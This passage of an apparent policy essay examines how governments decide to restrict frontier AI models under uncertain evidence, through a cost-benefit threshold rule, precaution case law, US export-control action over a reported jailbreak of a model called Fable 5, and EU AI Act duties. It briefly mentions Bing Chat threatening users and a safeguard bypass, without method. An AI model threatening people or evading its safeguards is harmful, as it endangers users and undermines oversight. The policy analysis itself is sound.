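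The experts were at least five years out on a subject they knew well. But experts don't always err by underestimating AI, so this mistake alone isn't enough reason for regulators to assume the worst. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, far fewer of the people with AI finished than the researchers had planned for. A planning assumption isn't quite a forecast, but these were specialists making a serious estimate. They were also too optimistic about the people without AI, so they may simply have misjudged how hard the work was.

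The estimates of harm are even less reliable. In the institute's 2026 study, forecasters only about doubled their estimate of outbreak risk in response to fivefold uplift in the laboratory. In the 2025 study, experts multiplied their estimate by five in response to a high score on a written test. Success in the laboratory is much stronger evidence of danger than a test score, so one would expect it to raise the estimates more.

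The two studies surveyed different people and used different questions, and the later forecasters may already have allowed for models that do well on written tests. But a regulator would need these numbers to weigh a restriction against its drawbacks, and regulators won't be able to correct them quickly from experience. If the true risk of such an epidemic were 1.5% a year, there would still be about an 86% chance of a decade without one.

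## When is it right to act before the evidence is settled?

Regulators who can't learn the true risk from experience still have to decide what to do about the next model. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the evidence dilemma. Their 2026 edition warns that acting too early risks "ineffective or even harmful interventions". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition, which was milder about early action, saying it might be "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2025 edition was blunter about delay, warning that it might make mitigation impossible if capabilities suddenly leapt ahead. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave open how a government should choose.

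### A rule for restricting and lifting

Suppose that restricting a model costs *b* a day, mainly in work that defenders and other honest users can't do. If the model is dangerous, leaving it freely available costs *h* a day in extra harm. If it is harmless, leaving it available costs nothing. A regulator who puts the probability of danger at *p* should restrict the model when

*p* × *h* > *b*, which is the same as *p* > *b* / *h*.

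This is the earlier comparison of the two errors, adapted to a decision that the regulator can revisit every day. Here honest users bear the cost *b* whether or not the danger is real, since they lose the model either way. (The two formulas agree if *D*, the earlier cost of releasing a dangerous model, is what remains of *h* after subtracting *b*.)

Suppose restricting a model loses 1 unit of benefit a day (*b*), and leaving it available does 20 units of harm a day if it is dangerous (*h*). The threshold for restricting it is then 5%. A partner reports a jailbreak, and the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it makes the model dangerous. The expected harm from leaving the model available is 2 units a day, which is more than the benefit lost by restricting it, so the regulator restricts it.

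Testers then compare what people can do with the jailbroken model to what they can do with the tools they already have, and find no uplift. Suppose this test would find no uplift 20% of the time if the model were dangerous and 90% of the time if it were harmless. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 20 of those would pass the test. The other 900 would be harmless, and 810 of those would pass. So 20 of the 830 models that passed would be dangerous, or about 2.4%. That is below the threshold, so the regulator should lift the restriction. If the test had found uplift, the probability that the model was dangerous would have risen to about 47%, and the restriction should stay.

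The quality of the test matters as much as the result. If the testers had used such a small computing budget that a dangerous model would pass 60% of the time, the same clean result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only to about 6.9%. The regulator would then have to keep the restriction and ask for a better test.

The example also shows the value of a test. Without one, the restriction would keep causing a loss of 1 a day. With the original test, the average loss falls to 0.57 a day, because the regulator can safely lift most of the restrictions. Each day the test is delayed therefore adds an avoidable loss of 0.43, nearly half the loss from the restriction. A regulator who restricts a model on thin evidence should order the test the same day.

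### Where the rule breaks down

The threshold depends on *h*, and people disagree sharply about *h*. If *h* is 50 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 2%, and the restriction should stay even after the clean test. If *h* is 5, the threshold is 20%, and the regulator should never have restricted the model. The decision also depends on the starting probability. An official who began at 30% would still be at 8.7% after the test and would want to keep the restriction.

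*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of risks from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. This objection is weaker for a jailbreak that testers can try on real software, but it still applies to estimating how much harm would result from uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker.

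Officials who refuse to estimate *p* still have to make a decision. If everyone accepts that *h* is 20 times *b*, leaving the model available makes sense only if *p*, the chance of danger, is below 5%. Officials can calculate this threshold and ask whether anyone who has seen the evidence would believe the chance is that low.

The costs also change over time, so a restriction that was right at first can become wrong without any new evidence about the model. A security team that loses a model for two days can postpone its work, but after two months it has a backlog of unrepaired flaws. *h* should include only harm that the restriction prevents, so it may shrink as open-weight models catch up.

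The rule fails most seriously for open-weight models. Suppose *b* is still 1 and *h* is still 20, but *p* is only 4%, so the rule favours release. A test due in 10 days will show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the regulator is planning for the next 200 days.

If the developer hosts the model, the regulator can allow its release now and withdraw it if it fails the test, with an expected loss of 15.6. Restricting the model until the result arrives has a slightly higher expected loss, 17.6. But if the developer publishes the parameters now, the regulator cannot withdraw the model after a failed test, and the expected loss is 160. The rule therefore gives the right answer for the hosted model but a very bad one for the open-weight model.

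This argument for waiting holds only if someone is going to run the test. Without a test, keeping the open-weight model restricted for all 200 days would result in a loss of 200, which is more than the expected loss from releasing it.

### Precaution in European and trade law

Environmental and health regulators faced this problem long before AI. At the Rio conference in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version of the precautionary principle gives regulators little help in deciding when to act or how far to go.

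The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more specific. Before officials invoke the principle, they must identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as completely as possible. The principle applies if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure that follows should meet six conditions:

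- It is proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures already taken in similar areas.
- It takes account of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- The authorities review it as new evidence arrives.
- It can make somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence.

Precautionary measures can be as severe as stopping a product's distribution or ordering its withdrawal from the market, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. But the European Commission also accepted that the right response is sometimes a research project or no action, and it said that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political responsibility.

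Where products such as medicines need approval before sale, the law treats them as dangerous until the producer shows otherwise. Elsewhere, officials may shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission would not make that a general rule.

The Commission's guidance that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations applies poorly to AI. It helps regulators decide when a company's profits conflict with public health, but not when both sides of a dispute are citing security, as they were over Fable 5. The Commission had health and the environment in mind, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now also refers to precaution.

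In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban in court, arguing that the EU had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, the Court of First Instance in Luxembourg rejected all of Pfizer's claims on 11 September 2002 (case T-13/99).

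The court held that officials don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but they can't act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" (quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law). Before acting, they must assess how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. These are roughly the *p* and *h* of the rule, though the court did not require numbers.

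The EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk from virginiamycin. The court allowed the EU institutions to depart from that advice because they gave reasons and relied on other scientific work of comparable quality. A government that restricts a model against its own testers' advice could reasonably meet the same condition.

The World Trade Organization adds a duty to keep looking for evidence. Its agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health normally requires scientific evidence for trade restrictions. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government restrict trade provisionally, but the government must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The European Commission reads "provisional" as lasting until the science develops, with no fixed deadline. That is sensible, but a measure could last indefinitely if nobody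 does the research.

A 1999 WTO ruling partly addresses when regulators may act before the evidence is settled. Japan required exporters to prove that their pest treatment worked on each variety of fruit separately. The Appellate Body found that Japan had neither sought the missing evidence nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. It also found that what counts as reasonable depends partly on how hard the evidence is to get. By that standard, a restriction on an AI model should be short, since testers can compare models in days or weeks. The order on Fable 5 was provisional in effect, since it ended after 18 days.

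These rules don't govern restrictions on AI models, but some lawyers want to extend precaution much further. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law, through the precautionary principle and the right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that nobody knows the probability and rely on general agreement that it isn't zero.

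Even if they are right about the duty, it does little to help a regulator decide about a particular model. When *h* is as large as human extinction, *b* / *h* is close to zero, and almost any suspicion would justify a restriction. But nearly every policy has some chance of contributing to disaster, including a restriction that hands the lead to a less careful developer. The Pfizer court's demand for an assessment of probability helps guard against this reasoning.

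### Lead in petrol and benzene at work

American courts have dealt with similar questions by interpreting individual statutes, and two cases from the same period show how much the outcome can depend on the statute's wording and the judges.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed it to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the agency had no proof that lead from car exhausts had harmed anyone. The evidence was indirect, because people also absorb lead from food, water and paint.

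In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that "endanger" means something less than actual harm. He said the court would not demand step-by-step proof of cause and effect when a statute is precautionary and the evidence is uncertain because it is at the frontier of science. He also thought a small chance of a great harm could endanger the public as much as a large chance of a smaller one, which is the reasoning behind multiplying *p* by *h*. The agency still needed a rational basis and could not act on a guess.

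Much of the best evidence came after the restriction on lead, which itself provided a test. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%.

The *Benzene* case (1980) had the opposite outcome. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high doses, and OSHA reasoned that it should set the lowest limit industry could achieve because nobody could identify a safe dose.

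The Supreme Court set the new limit aside. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit. He did not require certainty and let the agency use cautious assumptions. As a rough guide, he suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer was clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance might well be.

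The agency only had to show that a significant risk probably existed. The risk itself could be quite small, so the agency did not have to prove that harm was more likely than not.

Suppose a statute gave regulators power over AI models, and a partner reported a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5. Under the approach in *Ethyl*, suggestive evidence and a reasoned judgement might be enough to act. Under the approach in *Benzene*, the regulator would first have to show that the jailbreak probably created a significant risk, which would require evidence about uplift as well as access. The stricter approach protects developers much better against a mistaken recall, but it is slower. OSHA did the risk assessment and readopted its benzene limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

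### The argument over "evidence-based" AI policy

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Five days earlier, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) had written in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of those risks could do more harm than good.

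Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard can prevent the evidence from appearing, because the existing evidence is biased. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A record of success can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

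Advocates of early action point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong. The danger also turned out to be real in both of these examples. A fair history of early action would have to include false alarms such as the swine flu scare of 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine gave about one in 100,000 of them a serious nerve disorder.

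Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation limits how they go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process regulation produces evidence.

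"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registering models, reporting incidents, publishing risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government institute for AI.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues applied their high standard to highly committal policy, where both *b* and the threshold *b* / *h* are large. They also favoured more transparency and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more study of what developers should disclose and which developers a law should cover, while Casper and colleagues would pass disclosure rules immediately and accept some unnecessary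 paperwork.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument on this point. In the invented example, a test was worth 0.43 a day, so a reporting rule that made the test possible would be worth having if its downside were 0.05. But they are too quick to call the downside negligible. They themselves report that companies already receive legal advice not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. A rule that required only disclosure might discourage companies from looking for dangers. Regulators would have to require the tests as well, which costs more.

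Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the statement's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups. Those five should have disclosed the ties, since readers might have weighed the call for a high standard differently. But the complaint doesn't refute the statement's warning about bad legislation.

Several people who wrote the statement later worked on the California report that Newsom requested after his veto, and there they took a broader view of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. They noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists understand a bomb far better than anyone understands how a model would affect crime or war, but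 it is a good answer to anyone who insists on waiting for casualties. They also recommended measures that produce evidence, such as reporting systems for harmful incidents and legal protection for outside researchers.

The 2024 statement proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses in advance. Transformer compared this to the "if-then commitments" that some safety researchers had been developing, in which a developer promises particular protections if its model reaches a particular capability. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do when it does. Agreeing in advance won't help much, though, if they later dispute whether the condition has been met. Developers tacitly admit this problem when they add protections because they "cannot rule out" a capability.

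Governments also change their minds about what counts as evidence. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), the Biden administration issued a memorandum in 2021 telling agencies to rely on the best available science and data. The Trump administration withdrew it four years later and ordered agencies to base decisions on reproducible and transparent science. Those are good qualities in published research, but if officials applied the standard strictly to AI, they could hardly use a test of a jailbreak that is too dangerous to publish, even if the testers had run it properly.

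### When restriction is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates its own risks. This is a stronger objection to precaution than a lack of evidence. For example, a regulator who delays a new medicine to avoid side effects leaves some patients to die of the disease. If the principle forbids every policy that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and delaying it.

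The argument fits dual-use AI well. Anyone who argues for caution about a model that finds flaws in hospital software still has to explain which choice is safer.

Supporters of precaution can reply that Sunstein criticizes an extreme version of it. The European Commission's version requires officials to examine the costs of acting and of not acting, which should include the harm from leaving defenders without a tool (part of *b* in the rule). This reply is correct, but it concedes a good deal, because once officials count the dangers on both sides, they can't decide by appealing to precaution and need estimates of both.

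Regulators rarely have to choose between a full restriction and none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that limiting a model to vetted defenders causes a loss of 0.3 a day, compared with 1 for a full restriction, and prevents 80% of the harm. With *h* at 20, vetted access has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of danger is between about 1.9% and 17.5%. That range includes both the 10% estimate from before the comparative test and the 2.4% estimate from after it. Two officials whose estimates of that probability differed by a factor of four could therefore support the same policy.

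The calculation assumes that officials can identify the defenders and admit them quickly. A vetting scheme that favours large American companies leaves out the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software and the foreign hospitals that use it. Each group it excludes raises *b* and makes vetted access less attractive.

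## How do American authorities decide?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on vetted access, in which officials and developers choose together which defenders get a powerful model early. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible beneficiaries. The order gives officials no new power to stop a release. When they wanted to do so in June, they used an export-control letter against Anthropic and an informal request to OpenAI.

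### The order of 2 June

The text that the White House published gave officials 60 days to set up a process, which works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold.
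3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
4. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days of early access, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted on the process. But the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about a particular model, so CAISI can help design the tests without a guaranteed say in a designation.

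The order sets no standard of proof for a designation, no deadline for making one and no way to appeal. It also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice build a biological virus would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that classifying the tests stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that outsiders can't learn what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The criticism is fair, since a count of the models tested and designated would help an attacker very little.

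The order's bar on mandatory licensing is narrow. It provides only that nothing in that section authorises a licensing requirement, and a later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The export-control order issued ten days later was therefore consistent with the text, though hardly with its spirit. Just Security argued that courts would immediately block mandatory licensing without a plausible basis in statute. For Fable 5, however, the Commerce Department cited a statute that leaves courts little room to intervene.

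### What officials have set up since August

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House planned to discuss the finished voluntary framework with companies in early August. The White House did not publish the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that Democrats were still asking for answers.

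A week later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what the secrecy left unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a lot to UK AISI because it has no legal power to demand access.

In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The government does not appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model, but it may have designated several, since the order doesn't require it to announce a designation.

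CAISI now stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office there, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official told The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. If so, the White House was already helping to run CAISI before the dispute over Fable 5.

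In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes the force's job as coordinating federal policy and dealing with companies, consumers and religious groups. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and its charter also calls for a review of how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents. Nothing announced so far gives it the power to approve or restrict a model. But its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, whom Transformer credited, among others, with the decision on Fable 5, so the force could easily end up making such decisions.

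### Restricting one model by letter

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by listing types of goods and technology in published regulations. It can act much faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. In August 2022 the department used this method to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. It published general rules on such chips that October.

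According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter to Anthropic cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.

Under the second provision, the department can require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach such a user or serve such a use. This standard of proof is very low, because the department doesn't have to show that anyone has diverted the item or is likely to. Nor does the regulation require it to show the company its evidence. A company that receives a letter has to apply for a licence or persuade officials to withdraw the letter, so the letter to Anthropic moved the burden of proof to the company.

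The letter was also far broader than the provision it relied on, which concerns military intelligence in a few countries. It banned access for nearly every foreigner, including British hospitals and Canadian students. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

Harvard Law Review makes the more basic objection that using Fable 5 may not involve an export at all. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the technology is "released." Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's parameters or source code. The department has said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

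The department could reply that a model's answers can reveal enough to copy it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

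The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which some individual answers might count as controlled technology because they contain information needed to make a controlled item. The theory would fit an answer containing a working attack tool better than one about cooking. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

Harvard Law Review seems to have the better argument about customers, based on the ordinary meaning of the rules. That argument doesn't apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the parameters, because giving them access is probably a release.

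### Could a court have checked the order?

Most federal agencies must give reasons that a court can examine. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Reagan administration's withdrawal of a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Officials had concluded that the belts might save few lives, because people could detach them, but had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice.

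The same month, the Court reviewed a technical prediction much less strictly. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, it let nuclear regulators assume, when licensing power plants, that permanently stored waste would not leak. The Court said judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its area of expertise and at the frontiers of science.

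Under these two cases, the Commerce Department would have had to justify restricting Fable 5 by explaining why Amazon's finding warranted withdrawing the model and why a milder step, such as a deadline for a new classifier, would not be enough. If it had, a court would probably have accepted its prediction of what attackers could do with the bypass. The nuclear regulators earned that deference by publicly setting out their assumption and its uncertainties, whereas Lutnick's letter contained no prediction.

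Neither case applies directly, though, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. A company can't ask a court to strike down an export restriction merely for being unreasonable or unexplained, but it can still argue that the restriction violates the Constitution or that the department plainly exceeded its powers.

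The second argument is very hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had put on a trade blacklist over allegations of forced labour. The court said a challenger must show that the department violated a specific statutory prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". So a judge might think that using Fable 5 probably isn't a release, and still uphold the order because the law isn't clear enough.

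A constitutional claim might have done better. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms it was building near a Navy site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but in 2014 the same appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic, which says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, could have made a similar complaint. The government would have replied that Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas nobody has a constitutional right to export. That reply is weaker here because the order predictably cut off American customers too.

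No court seems to have settled these questions. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that cloud access to a model is not a release. The department lifted the order a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged measure has ended, although they make an exception for short-lived measures that are likely to affect the same party again. An official who keeps a restriction short may therefore never have to defend it in court.

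### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the order on Fable 5. Instead it offered a preview to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted the partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news".

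On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay had lasted 12 days.

OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the preview. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published what further evidence officials wanted, which agency asked for it or what changed their minds. The request came more than a month before the voluntary framework was ready. The executive order also deals only with access for the government and trusted partners, so it gives officials no say over when a model goes on general release.

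The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, agrees and says the foundation predicted this when Trump signed the order. They are probably right about the pressure. OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a rival's product, and this very likely influenced its decision.

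But a real licensing system would have been better for OpenAI in some ways. A licence applicant usually knows what to submit, how long the decision should take and how to appeal. A company that agrees to an informal request gets none of this, and because it agreed, there may be no government decision for a court to review. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

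### When export controls caught the defenders

The United States has been through a similar dispute. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for what they called "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

The new controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The exclusion was meant to spare victims and researchers who had a copy of some malware, but the wording about technology was very broad. A researcher who explains to a foreign software company how to exploit a flaw in its product passes on much the same knowledge that a spyware maker needs.

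In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences to keep researching and reporting flaws. The controls were already causing damage abroad, where some countries had adopted them. That year HP pulled out of a Tokyo hacking contest that awards researchers prizes for revealing flaws so that companies can fix them. HP could not be sure of complying with Japan's version of the controls.

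The department withdrew its proposal to revise it, and in 2016 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who later read Amazon's report on Fable 5, was one of the security specialists who helped. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to cyber incidents. The American rules that followed took effect in 2022.

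The exemptions depend on what people do with the knowledge, since attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Lutnick's order of 12 June had no such exemption, although his later list of approved organisations was a crude version of one.

Officials who favour letters can fairly point out that the Wassenaar dispute took years and that a dangerous model might do damage in days. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the department left defenders out of the June order. It had learned from the 2015 proposal that a broad control on hacking tools would affect them first.

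### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising those assessments and how far outsiders took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

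California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. An honest and reasonable mistake about that risk is not a violation. The state can therefore challenge whether a developer told the truth and kept its promises, but it can't block a model over a disagreement about whether the risk is acceptable. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 probably wouldn't even have been a reportable incident, because nobody was hurt and nobody lost control of the model.

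New York came closer to regulating the risk itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and creates a state office to oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. The office could become a useful source of expertise, but it can't overrule a developer's decision to release a model.

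Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should check AI developers' work. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow independence rules, without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models and given developers with certificates some protection from lawsuits. SB 813 would at least have let someone outside the company refuse certification. But certification would have been voluntary, and certifiers that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient.

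### The September accord and a proposal for mandatory review

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four commitments: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary. It sets no common testing method and gives the government no role in appointing the auditors, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass even if it accepted far too much risk. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

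Congress may go further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would look for serious cyber capabilities and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would be wider than the one in Trump's order. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by early January, but the Democrats then take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats are eager to investigate AI companies.

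Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release it anyway. That rule would give the NSA a good reason to work quickly, but a model that is unusually hard to test could reach the public because the agency ran out of time.

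## How do the EU, the UK and China decide?

The European Union already has much of what the American AI Security Act would create. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, order its developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, take the model off the EU market. Britain has skilled testers but no comparable powers. China makes companies pass a review before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the review mostly covers political and other sensitive content.

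### Which models face the EU's strictest rules

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The companies that supply these models ("providers" in the Act) must address dangers including cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

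Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This is a crude measure of danger, but nobody has to test the model's hacking skill to apply it. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate computing power long before training ends, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

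The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of "its specific characteristics". If it can't demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the argument. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, whereas the American order of 2 June leaves it on the government.

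The provider's best argument will often be that newer models have overtaken its own, because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This baseline also moves, so a model might leave the strict category without becoming less dangerous. The Commission can guard against this by itself designating a model, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. A provider that objects can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only if it has new reasons. Six months would be far too long to wait if designation took the model off sale, but it only adds duties.

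In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) fairly describes the Act as turning uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it. This flexibility lets the Commission respond to an unfamiliar danger without new legislation, but makes its decisions harder to predict.

### Precaution and comparison in the Code of Practice

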